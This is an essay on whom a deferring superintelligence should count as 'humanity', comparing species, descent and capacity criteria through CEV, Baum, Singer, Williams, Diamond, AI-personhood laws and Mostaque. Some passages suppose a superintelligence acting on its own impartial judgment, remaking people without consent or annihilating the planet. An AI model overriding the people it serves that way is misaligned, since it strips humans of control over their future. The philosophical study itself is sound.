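# Species Membership or Personhood: Who Counts as Human When a Superintelligence Defers to Humanity

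## What it means for a superintelligence to defer to humanity

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Such a system could reshape the world, so writers on AI ethics have asked what it should aim at. One family of answers is that it should aim at whatever humanity wants. This is deference, which means that the AI acts on what a group wants or decides rather than on its own view of what is best.

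A superintelligence that defers to humanity needs a rule for who belongs to humanity. The rule could be based on biology, so that a being counts if it belongs to the human species, or on personhood, so that a being counts if its mind has certain abilities. Almost everyone today would list the same roughly eight billion people, but the choice of rule already matters for people with disabilities so severe that they may lack the abilities by which philosophers usually define a person. It would also matter a great deal if genetic engineering or moving minds onto computers made people differ from one another far more than they do now.

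### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most fully described form of deference is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred decides to ask for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition, because Fred would ask for it if he knew the facts.

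CEV applies this idea to everyone at once, and to questions much harder than where a diamond is. The AI models each person's mind and works out what that person would want under several conditions. The first two are that we "knew more", as when Fred learns which box to pick, and "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. The third is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less, so his extrapolated volition does not include the murder. The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together", so the AI has to model people influencing one another as well as thinking alone.

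Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and keeps options open where they diverge. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though by the end of the same essay he doubted that rules of this kind belonged in the first version. People's wishes determine which of a person's desires should count, and can rewrite or replace the procedure itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking what procedure humanity would want. If humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

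This process needs a set of minds to extrapolate from, called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is "humanity's billions as they exist today". Their extrapolated majority would decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, for example.

A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, moves the base into the definition itself. The AI does what "currently existing humans" would want if three things were true of them:

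1. They knew everything the AI knew.
2. They could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments.
3. They knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or more ability to change themselves.

The AI acts only to the extent that most existing humans, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings because people don't agree on them. The entry recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and never for a first attempt.

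Arbital's base includes very young children, tribes with no outside contact, and any cryonics patients (people preserved at very low temperatures after death) whom someone could still revive. It excludes other mammals, the dead and intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, largely because "everyone now alive" is the simplest boundary that rival groups could agree on. Even the short phrase "currently existing human" needs interpreting, because a census could not settle whether it covers cryonics patients.

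CEV is more than twenty years old and still draws replies. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats it as perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and objects that this idea reduces moral disagreement to misunderstanding, lack of time to think and impulses that our best selves would reject. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, would not let any extrapolated wish override honesty or lawfulness, since an idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deception. Both objections concern what an AI does with people's wishes, so they arise only after someone has settled whose wishes those are.

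An AI can also defer to humanity without extrapolating what people would want. In a vote, it follows people's actual decisions, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky expected CEV to move towards direct voting as people grew wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Under a rule of consent, the AI may act only if each person affected agrees. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a "will of humanity" through organised public deliberation and represents it as a matrix with one row for each human being. It defines humanity as "the totality of all human beings", which leaves open who counts as a human being. Voting, consent and the matrix all require a decision about whom to include.

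### Having a say and having interests

A six-year-old is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake, even though she cannot vote in a general election. Nobody infers from her lack of a vote that her pain matters less than an adult's, or that the government may neglect her schooling.

Standing, by contrast, is what she lacks at the polling station. A being has standing with an AI that practises deference if the AI must take that being's wishes or values as input. Something can also have standing without having a welfare of its own. A company that owns shares in another company votes at the other company's meetings, though few people think that a company has a welfare.

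Animals show this gap in CEV. Arbital keeps other mammals out of the base while allowing that their suffering may matter a great deal. Their protection would therefore depend on people in the base who care about them. Even a small minority with strong feelings might be enough, since most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply their needs. Arbital's reason for accepting this arrangement is that someone can care about a creature's welfare without wanting its extrapolated wishes, which might be very strange, to help steer the world.

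Young children can't vote on the project any more than cows can, but Arbital includes them in CEV, partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because ignoring powerless people who are alive now seems worse than ignoring the dead. CEV therefore gives a say to many people who can't vote in any democracy.

Philosophers have written far more about moral status, meaning how much and in what way a being's interests count, than about standing. Their arguments bear on standing only with a further premise, such as that any being whose interests count fully should also have its wishes consulted. The six-year-old gives us reason to doubt that this premise is obvious, since her interests count fully but she cannot vote. Excluding her from elections has seemed acceptable largely because adults look after her interests and she will eventually have a vote. A being that lacks standing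 with a superintelligence may have no one to look after its interests, or may never gain standing.

### What the designers have to decide

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, the risk analyst Seth Baum (2020) points out that CEV has the structure of social choice, in which a group's decision is derived from its members' views. Anyone who designs such an AI decides whose values to include (standing), how the AI finds out what those values are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation).

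Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how fast to travel from its occupants' habits. Driving fast saves the occupants time but creates more pollution for everyone else. A designer who lets the car learn only from its occupants denies standing to everyone outside it, perhaps without realizing they have made that choice.

What an AI concludes about people's values can depend on how it measures them. Suppose one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watches her behaviour will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will slow down, and either can claim to have found her real view. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. Estimates of the rate at which people discount future gains and losses ranged from −6%, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for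 nothing, depending largely on the method. Voting, market purchases, opinion surveys and CEV's extrapolation are all ways of measuring what people value.

For aggregation the classic difficulty is Condorcet's paradox. Three voters rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter X | A | B | C |
| Voter Y | B | C | A |
| Voter Z | C | A | B |

Of three people, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. Counting how strongly each person holds each preference may settle the choice, but then the AI needs a way to compare those strengths between people.

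Whether a being has standing is a separate question from how to measure its wishes and how much weight to give them when aggregating. A being with standing may still be outweighed by others. It also need not be able to state its wishes, though finding them out is sometimes very hard. Yudkowsky raises this worry about infants, and also mentions people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. An AI that extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind might produce a kind of super-infant and never an adult, because the expectation that babies will grow up lies in their genes and their parents, not in the baby's own psychology. Someone could therefore be sure that an infant has standing and still have no idea what wishes to attribute to it.

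Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI. A process that decides who belongs must already have members. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky's chimpanzees would likewise depend on an electorate that someone else had chosen. It is also unclear whether such an electorate would correct a bad initial definition.

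### Who counts as human

Proposals for deference tend to say "humankind" or "humans" without specifying who that includes. Baum criticizes them for giving standing to some portion of humanity, often without saying which. Beyond humans, he lists other animals, ecosystems, extraterrestrials, "posthumans" (people changed by technology), and AI systems as beings that might merit standing.

*So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser's early and since superseded list of open research problems in AI safety, includes the questions "Why extrapolate the values of humans alone?" and "What counts as a human?" Muehlhauser wonders whether the restriction to humans would be speciesism, a critical term for giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species. He suggests that it might be justified because only humans can reason about their own preferences. But some humans cannot do this,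 so the justification would at most support including the humans who can, along with any other beings that can. Muehlhauser adds that the boundary would matter less if the values of many different kinds of agent converged under extrapolation, but he thinks it far from clear that they do.

The biological answer looks firmer, but it may not stay that way. If genetic modification became common, some people's descendants might no longer be able to have children with unmodified humans. Biologists who define species by interbreeding would then have reason to count two species. A reader commenting on the essay *Moral Alignment* grants that humanity is a fairly natural category for now, but asks what would happen if it split into separate branches, or if people raised the intelligence of apes and wanted the apes to count too.

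Three rules make the vague word precise:

- **The species criterion** gives standing to the living members of *Homo sapiens*.
- **The descent criterion** gives it to those who come from human beings by an unbroken line, whatever they have since become.
- **The capacity criterion** gives it to any being with the mental abilities of a person. A person, in this sense, is a being with abilities such as self-awareness, reasoning and acting on reasons, whatever its species.

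Rules that combine these are possible too.

The three criteria currently pick out nearly the same beings, though this overlap is not logically necessary. Every living member of *Homo sapiens* has human parents, and human parents have only human children, so the first two criteria give the same list. Most of the people on that list have the abilities of a person, and no other being indisputably has them, although Baum discusses both great apes and AI systems as candidates. The capacity criterion already differs from the other two in some cases, such as newborn babies. Technology could make all three diverge by producing descendants of humans who belong to no existing species, or minds with every ability of a person and no human ancestor.

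These rules are hardest to apply to three groups. People with profound cognitive disability have an intellectual disability so severe that they may lack the abilities that define a person. Enhanced people would have abilities raised far above the present human range by biological or technical means. The third group is no longer wholly biological. It consists of uploads, which are minds run on a computer from a detailed copy of a particular human brain, and merged persons, whose thinking is partly done by machine components joined to the brain. Radical enhancement, uploading and merging on this scale are still hypothetical, but people with profound cognitive disability are alive now and would be among the "currently existing humans" when such a system was switched on.

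## Counting the members of the species Homo sapiens

The species criterion gives standing to all living members of *Homo sapiens*, regardless of their abilities. A newborn, a professor and a man in a coma all qualify on the same ground, and none of them can lose standing by falling ill or becoming unpopular.

This is a considerable advantage, because governments have long decided that some human beings do not fully count. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that Roman law treated slaves as property and that English common law merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. Such exclusions have often relied on claims about ability. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), Aristotle thought that some people lacked foresight and the capacity to deliberate, and were therefore natural slaves. The species criterion, applied honestly,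 would have included these people whatever their abilities.

### A boundary people can check and agree on

Species is also easy to check. A cheek swab can distinguish a human being from any other living animal, and usually a glance is enough. A test of self-awareness or reasoning would need examiners and a pass mark, and whoever chose the pass mark could set it to exclude people they disliked. If the superintelligence ran the test, it would be choosing whom it had to obey.

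Rival groups would also have to accept the boundary before anyone switched the system on. Arbital treats the people now alive as a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out, even if each would have preferred another. Besides the strangeness of animals' extrapolated wishes, Arbital gives another fairly weak reason for leaving out other mammals. Including them might be a permanent mistake, whereas extrapolated humans could always decide to let them in later. Arbital concedes that the developers could use both reasons to justify extrapolating only themselves.

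The main reason to count only living people is political. They can pay for the project, block it or resent being excluded, while cows and the dead cannot.

A commenter on the entry denies that the boundary stands out so clearly. Alice might want equal weight for each living person, and Bob equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, might want weight to follow present influence. Dennis might add all the humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might add future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. These are good objections to counting only living people and to weighting them equally, but weaker objections to counting only humans, since only Bob's proposal clearly extends beyond the species.

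A more serious weakness is that the political argument depends on who has power. It excludes cows because they cannot object. If AI systems or radically altered people could one day object effectively, the same reasoning would favour including them, and keeping the old boundary might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Arbital does not rely on power alone, since it includes infants and uncontacted tribes.

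### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists have never agreed on a single definition of a species. Under the best-known definition, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr put forward in 1942, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another in nature and, as a rule, cannot breed with outsiders. The definition applies to populations, so an infertile woman belongs to the species because her population interbreeds.

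Other biologists compare the genomes of many animals, find dense clusters with few or no intermediates, and count each cluster as a species. Living humans form one such cluster. It is far from chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, because every population in between has died out. A third definition treats a species as a branch of the evolutionary tree, made up of organisms with a common ancestor and a history separate from other branches. This makes a species something like a very large family, an idea developed further in the descent criterion.

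The three definitions give the same list for people alive today, but they differ on Neanderthals. Neanderthals had children with our ancestors, and most people with ancestry outside Africa carry one or two per cent Neanderthal DNA. By a strict interbreeding test Neanderthals were therefore *Homo sapiens*, though many specialists who define species by clusters or branches classify them as a separate species. An AI would need to choose between the definitions only if someone brought a Neanderthal back, or if enhancement split humans into groups that could not interbreed.

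*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* raises more familiar cases. Mules have parents of two species, and a sheep-goat chimera combines genetic material from a sheep and a goat. A comparable animal with a large share of human cells would be hard to classify under the species criterion. Because one species evolves gradually into another, some beings may belong to no species.

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that we should not expect to find a trait that all humans share and nothing else has. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing individuals who lack traits typical of their species, so a trait that is unique to a species is seldom universal in it. No other animal has grammatical language, for instance, but some humans never acquire it. Universal traits, such as having a heart, usually come from distant ancestors and also occur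 in other species. A trait might be both universal and unique for a while, but only by chance, and further evolution could change that.

Hull's argument does not refute the species criterion, because neither interbreeding nor ancestry requires a common trait. It is a much bigger problem for the view that species matters because humans are rational or can speak. Some humans are not rational and cannot speak, so anyone who holds this view must either switch to a rule about abilities or claim that being human matters in itself. Hull could not see why people had to be essentially alike to have rights.

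### Why a human genome is not enough

The cheek swab would also admit too much. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, who died later that year, and laboratories around the world still grow them. The cells' DNA, though badly scrambled, is human. So is the DNA of brain organoids, which are small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Whether an organoid could have interests is a serious question, but nobody proposes to give every cell culture a share in deciding the future. Counting genomes would also give the wrong number of people, because identical twins share one genome and a few people, whose bodies formed from two fused embryos, have two.

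The rule therefore has to count only living human organisms, meaning whole bodies whose parts work together to keep them alive. This excludes cell lines, organoids, donated kidneys and corpses in which some cells are still living, but it does not clearly exclude embryos, which many biologists would call human organisms at a very early stage.

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a defence of the moral importance of being human, the philosopher Bernard Williams thinks that an embryo is human but not yet a human being. He borrows a joke from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a man looking forward to a chicken dinner can fairly complain if his host serves him an omelette of fertilized eggs. The question matters less for deference than for the abortion debate, since an embryo without a nervous system has no wishes for an AI to extrapolate. A designer would still have to choose the stage of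 development at which to start counting people, and the concept of a species doesn't help with that choice.

### Species in the law

US federal law uses live birth as its test for who counts as a person. Under section 8 of title 1 of the United States Code, which Congress added in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in any federal statute include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive", however early the birth. Breathing, a heartbeat, a pulsing umbilical cord or a definite voluntary movement is enough to show life. The section does not affect legal status before birth, and it requires no mental ability. It also does not define the species, presumably because nobody in 2002 expected a baby's species to be in doubt.

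Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Chesterman writes that legal systems grant it to natural persons for "the simple fact of being human", but they have also granted it to corporations, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Being human is now enough for legal personhood, but it has never been necessary. Chesterman thinks most states could extend some form of it to AI systems, though he argues that they should not do so now.

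Some US legislators want to rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, summarizing a survey of such laws, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood, consciousness or both. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) records a favourable report on it by 20 April.

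AI was not always the main target. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri shared one list of eleven things that could never be legal persons, with definitions copied from Utah's law. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases. Its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Ohio's sponsor, asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, answered that humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. None of the nine laws and bills the article counted has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of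 powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Tennessee came closest to writing the species criterion into state law. As filed in February, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". The copy on LegiPlex, a legislative database, also defines a natural person as an individual living member of *Homo sapiens*, and the bill's definitions included the unborn from fertilization onwards. Summaries of the enacted version differ on how much of this survived. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) mentions only the change to "person", while the law firm Orrick also lists changes to "human being", "life" and "natural person". Either version would presumably exclude an upload, which is software even though it copies a human brain. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the states with laws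 against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. Some supporters of embryo personhood appeal to what an embryo may become, and the article asks why the same reasoning would not support personhood for AI.

All these laws concern the rights and duties that an AI could hold. A state could deny AI personhood without specifying whose wishes an AI must follow. Lopsided votes like Oklahoma's give the focal-point argument some support, because they suggest that people readily accept a line between humans and machines. The support is modest because the bills have met almost no organized opposition and legislators have heard little from experts on AI or consciousness.

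### The charge of speciesism

People have also favoured their own race. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that favouring humans as such, which he calls speciesism, is the same kind of mistake. Cora Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) sets out his argument before rejecting it. On Singer's view, any being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and those interests deserve equal consideration. Someone who tells a neighbour, "You cannot live here because you are black," and someone who thinks it acceptable to experiment on an animal because it cannot talk both cite a difference that is irrelevant to the interest at stake. If the inability to speak were the reason, it would also be acceptable to experiment on people who cannot speak because of brain damage. Almost nobody accepts that, so Singer concludes that the real reason is species.

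Singer's argument is about moral status, so it does not follow that animals should have a say. Diamond notes that a follower of Singer can explain why he does not demand votes for dogs by saying that their interests differ from ours. The charge, when applied to standing, is strongest where the species criterion excludes a being that has views about the future and can express them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. The species criterion gives standing to the child but not to the superchimp, even if the two could argue with each other about the decision.

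Williams thinks Singer misunderstands what people are doing when they favour humans. Humans are more important to us, and Williams thinks the preference need not express anything more. Some critics take it as a claim that humans matter more in the grand scheme of things, but Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant.

A harder objection is that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on skin colour alone. They made false claims about intelligence or character that served to protect the system. By contrast, people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help because of that fact, without relying on a theory about human intelligence that a critic could expose.

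He then asks his opponents why self-awareness should affect how we treat a creature if being human does not. If they reply that we value self-awareness, then we value humanity too. If they reply that self-awareness is simply better, they are again appealing to the universe's point of view.

Singer thinks suffering is what ultimately matters, and many utilitarians picture an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. Williams thinks taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people who really guided their actions by it would annihilate the planet if they could. The ideal observer can only watch, but a superintelligence that acted on impartial concern and deferred to nobody could carry out the destruction Williams feared.

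*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* questions the contrast with racism. "It's a human being" may sound compelling to us only because we are human, just as "he's white" may sound compelling to white supremacists. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against a similar criticism by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Grau points out that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference did not prove the human preference innocent. For many of us, concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value we might use to justify it. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it would do little to reassure someone outside the group, since a racist who stopped offering bad reasons and simply preferred his own race would have a basic value too. Shelly Kagan has tried a different reply to Singer, that most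 people's real preference is for persons, which leads towards rules that combine species membership with capacity.

Diamond starts from everyday practices. She writes as a vegetarian who thinks Singer's arguments miss what is important about people and animals. People do not eat their dead, even when someone has died in a car accident and the meat would be good to eat. An objection to killing or causing pain cannot explain this directly, because the person is already dead. People also hold a funeral for a two-day-old child and not for a puppy, and they give children names instead of numbers. Diamond thinks that having duties to human beings is part of what gives us the idea of a human being, whereas Singer's approach suggests that we first find out what a human being is and then work out what we owe it. In *Response to McNaughton* (2015) she recalls describing a human being as someone who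 has "a human life to lead".

Diamond sees the danger that people in a slave society might learn what a slave is in much the same way, by living among masters and slaves. She doubts that it works quite like that, and says she is describing where moral thought begins, not yet trying to justify anything. But a designer who has to exclude someone needs a justification. Diamond's account also does not clearly favour the biological species. In *The Importance of Being Human* (1991) she defends the notion "human being" against the argument that ethics should replace it with "person", but her notion includes more than a biological classification, and the practices behind it can be extended. People give pets part of the character of a person by naming them and letting them into the house, and might one day do the same for uploads or machines.

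### Benevolent alien rulers

Williams tests his view with a science-fiction story that suits the subject of deference well. The aliens who arrive are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity".

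Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely have to spell it out, because no other animal can dispute it. He then gives the collaborators a harder case, in which the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who has dismissed loyalty to humanity as a prejudice may have to wonder whether the wish to survive is also a prejudice. Williams writes that "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

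A superintelligence that acted on its own view of what is best would closely resemble these aliens, so the story makes a strong case for deference. Even wise and kindly rulers would wrong people by remaking their lives without their agreement. The case for the species criterion is weaker, because the resisters could justify themselves without appealing to loyalty to their species. They could say that it is wrong to kill or remake persons against their will, and the superchimp could say the same on its own behalf. A utilitarian who cares only about total suffering would find this harder to say, but many people who reject speciesism are not utilitarians. Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their culture against assimilation, which does not involve loyalty to a species.

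Loyalty to one group also does not entitle its members to silence everyone else. Williams holds that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, since they cannot ask for a justification or argue back. A white man who thought the same about people of colour would be prejudiced just for thinking so. Williams says that if aliens came, a human who thought the same about them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". So on his account, the comparison with racism fails partly because animals cannot speak for themselves, and it is much stronger against anyone who would ignore a non-human that can.

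He allows that humans and aliens who were too different to live together might agree to leave each other alone. A single superintelligence whose decisions reached everyone would make that impossible. Loyalty could still justify humans insisting on a say for every human being. But they would need a further argument to deny a say to an articulate non-human living under the same AI. That could be Arbital's point about what rival groups will accept, or evidence that the non-human's wishes would endanger everyone else.

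## Counting those descended from human beings

The descent criterion counts everyone descended from human beings. Over time, it can cover different people than the species criterion does. For example, after fifty thousand years, the people of a Mars colony might look nothing like people on Earth and be unable to have children with them. Biologists would probably call the colonists a new species, so the species criterion would exclude them. The descent criterion would still count them because it requires only human ancestors.

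The descent rule can also be stricter than the interbreeding test. Suppose a laboratory assembled a baby molecule by molecule, with ordinary human DNA but no parents. She could grow up and have children with a human man, so the interbreeding test would count her as *Homo sapiens*. The descent rule would exclude her but include her children, through their father.

### Lineages and families

In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, the biologist Michael Ghiselin (1974) proposed that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of one particular thing. Biologists had long thought of species as classes, whose members share certain properties. Gold is a class in this sense, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it is and however it got there. On Ghiselin's view, a species has a proper name and no defining properties, and the organisms in it are its parts. He compared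 species to firms. An accountant and a welder can belong to the same firm without resembling each other, while someone who does identical work for a competitor does not belong to it.

David Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be historical entities, located in space and time, to play their part in evolution. On this view, according to the Evolving Thoughts blog post *what is an individual*, humanoids on another planet who were biologically identical to us would not be *Homo sapiens*, because they would have no place in our history. Michael Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, says most philosophers of biology now think that an organism belongs to its species because of its history, not anything inside it, although he has argued that internal properties matter too.

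This work makes descent a respectable answer to what ties human beings together, but it doesn't establish the descent criterion. A species in this sense can end, and on one common view it ends whenever it splits in two. Under the descent criterion, descendants still count after the species has ended, because the criterion covers what biologists call a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Biologists count sparrows as dinosaurs for the same reason. Ghiselin and Hull were also writing about classification, not about whose interests or wishes should count.

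People usually base the moral side of the idea on the notion of a human family. The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, refers to the rights of "all members of the human family". In an early version of Article 1, in the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Rights*, the drafters wrote that all men are brothers, and linked their freedom and equal dignity both to membership of one family and to reason. The final text keeps both ideas, with "reason and conscience" in one clause and "a spirit of brotherhood" in the next. Columbia University's *Article 1* credits the Commission on the Status of Women with changing "men" to "human beings". The drafters were thinking of people whom governments had recently treated as outside the family, not of distant descendants, so they had no need to choose between kinship and ability.

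In *Looking for Personality*, a First Things review of the philosopher Robert Spaemann's book *Persons*, the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender explains that Spaemann sees a species as first of all a reproductive community, with similarity secondary. On this view, human beings are related from the start, and a newborn belongs on the same terms as her mother. But Spaemann also held that if some members of another species showed the marks of personal life, all its members would count, so abilities still decide which species are included.

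### Mostaque's argument from origin

*Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (Mostaque, 2026) is the most developed recent statement of the descent view. Emad Mostaque, an AI entrepreneur who co-founded Stability AI, the company known for Stable Diffusion, published the paper himself. It grew out of a June 2026 Oxford Union debate on whether AI can attain personhood, in which Mostaque closed for the opposition, which won 173 votes to 128. He thinks the word "attain" is a mistake because nobody becomes a person by performing well. For example, a patient doesn't lose her personhood when she falls into a coma and earn it back when she wakes.

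Mostaque separates four things that people tend to run together when they ask whether a machine could be a person:

| | What it gives a being | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral patient | Its suffering counts, and nobody may torment it | The ability to suffer |
| Welfare | Claims to care and not to be abandoned | The ability to suffer, plus the duty its maker took on by making it |
| Liberty | Nobody may own it | For a made thing, its release by the owner |
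| Membership | A vote and a share in the community's force | Belonging to the line |

He calls all four "standings", though only membership resembles standing with an AI. He also uses "person" only for beings that belong to such a line, whatever their mental abilities.

Only membership in humanity depends on origin. If a machine could suffer, tormenting it would be just as wrong as if it had been born. Its maker might owe it more than a stranger would, as Victor Frankenstein owed more to his creature, and its owner could set it free. None of this would give it a vote. Mostaque points out that we don't give animals votes just because they feel pain.

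He discusses the vote directly, so his argument is closer to the question of deference than most of the literature on moral status. But his subject is membership in a human political community. Applying his argument to a superintelligence requires assuming that the people who share control of the state's force are also the people whose wishes a superintelligence should heed. This assumption seems fairly natural, since such a system could hold more force than any state.

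One of Mostaque's two main arguments for making membership depend on origin is about ownership. Nobody designed human beings or chose their purposes, whereas an artifact has a maker, who produced it from materials someone owned and for a purpose the maker chose. The law has long treated the maker of a genuinely new thing as its owner. It recognizes no way of coming to own a human being, and Mostaque reads the abolition of slavery as a formal declaration of this. Releasing an artifact ends the ownership but doesn't change the fact that someone once owned it. He compares a freed machine to a public blockchain, which is software that someone made and that now runs on thousands of computers without an owner.

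An intelligent alien that evolved elsewhere would be free from ownership, as we are. Mostaque therefore rejects the species criterion, which cannot explain that freedom. He would make treaties with the alien, as one sovereign people does with another, but would not give it a vote among humans. A machine could in principle reach the same position if its maker gave up every power to command, alter or dispose of it. It would then be the first person of its own line, but it still could not join the human line.

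The other argument is political, and Mostaque intends it to persuade even readers who reject the first. He calls any test of a quality that comes in degrees, such as reasoning, a "dial", because someone has to set its pass mark. The state controls force, so whoever sets the mark decides whom that force protects. Infants, disabled people, slaves, foreigners and the old have been the first to fail such tests. A test of consciousness would be no safer, since the powerful could deny that someone has an inner life. He argues that origin has no degrees for anyone to adjust.

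But ancestry has itself often been used to oppress people. Under slave law in the American colonies, children inherited their mother's status as slave or free, and racial states classified people by descent. Mostaque calls this the hardest objection to his view. He replies that a line drawn within humanity always needs a mark to separate the people who count from those who don't, and that someone can always demand a purer degree of that mark. A line around all of humanity needs no such mark, because it includes every living human. He cites a Jewish teaching that humanity began with a single man so that nobody could boast of a greater lineage than a neighbour's.

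The political argument is strong against tests of ability but gives less support to descent in particular. The species criterion also includes every living human without grading anyone, so for people alive today the argument supports both rules equally. The argument also depends on having no disputed cases, and Mostaque has to settle several. He counts children with edited genomes as members because, in his view, altering a child is not the same as authoring one. For a hybrid of human and animal, he would disregard percentages and ask whether the being is "held within a protected un-ownable line". For a being whose genome someone had written from nothing, he would ask whether its purposes are its own or whether a maker still has power over it. Someone has to judge these cases and would then control who counts, which is the danger the rule was supposed to remove.

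### Whether ancestry should outrank ability

Suppose two minds have the same abilities and equally well-considered views about the future they will both live in, but one has human great-grandparents and the other was made in a factory. Under the descent criterion, the AI should heed the first and ignore the second, which looks arbitrary unless something about ancestry explains the difference. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) takes a rival approach that leaves ancestry out. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's political conception of the person, which refers to the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good.

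Mostaque argues that origin is more than a biographical detail. He relies on the necessity of origin, a thesis that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous in *Naming and Necessity*. A wooden table would have been the same table if someone had painted it a different colour, but a table made with wood from a different tree would have been another table, however similar. Likewise, Kripke thought, a woman could not have been born to different parents, because any child of those parents would have been somebody else.

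Even if Kripke is right that no one could have had a different origin, this does little to support the descent criterion. Mostaque himself says it proves only that origin isn't accidental, not that it matters morally. But the thesis applies to every origin, and a property can make someone the individual she is without entitling her to anything. A serf could not have been born to the duke and duchess, for example, but that is no reason to give the duke's son more of a say.

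A machine that suffers while someone owns it looks very much like a slave, and Mostaque tries to explain why it isn't one. He argues that slave traders seized people whom nobody had made, so their claims of ownership were always false, whereas being property just means having been made from owned materials for a chosen purpose. He then considers a critic who grants that the machine suffers, points out that an alien with the same inner life would count as a person, and asks why descent should matter more than a present capacity for pain. Mostaque concedes that he has no metaphysical refutation of someone who thinks that only present properties matter, and relies instead on the political argument about dials.

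Mostaque concedes more than he suggests. He thinks that he and this critic agree about nearly everything, since he already grants a suffering machine protection from cruelty. But the critic can argue for standing without mentioning pain, by pointing to a machine that understands a decision, will live with the result and has reasons for wanting a different one. Mostaque's comparison with animals doesn't help him here, because animals have no views on how a society should be run.

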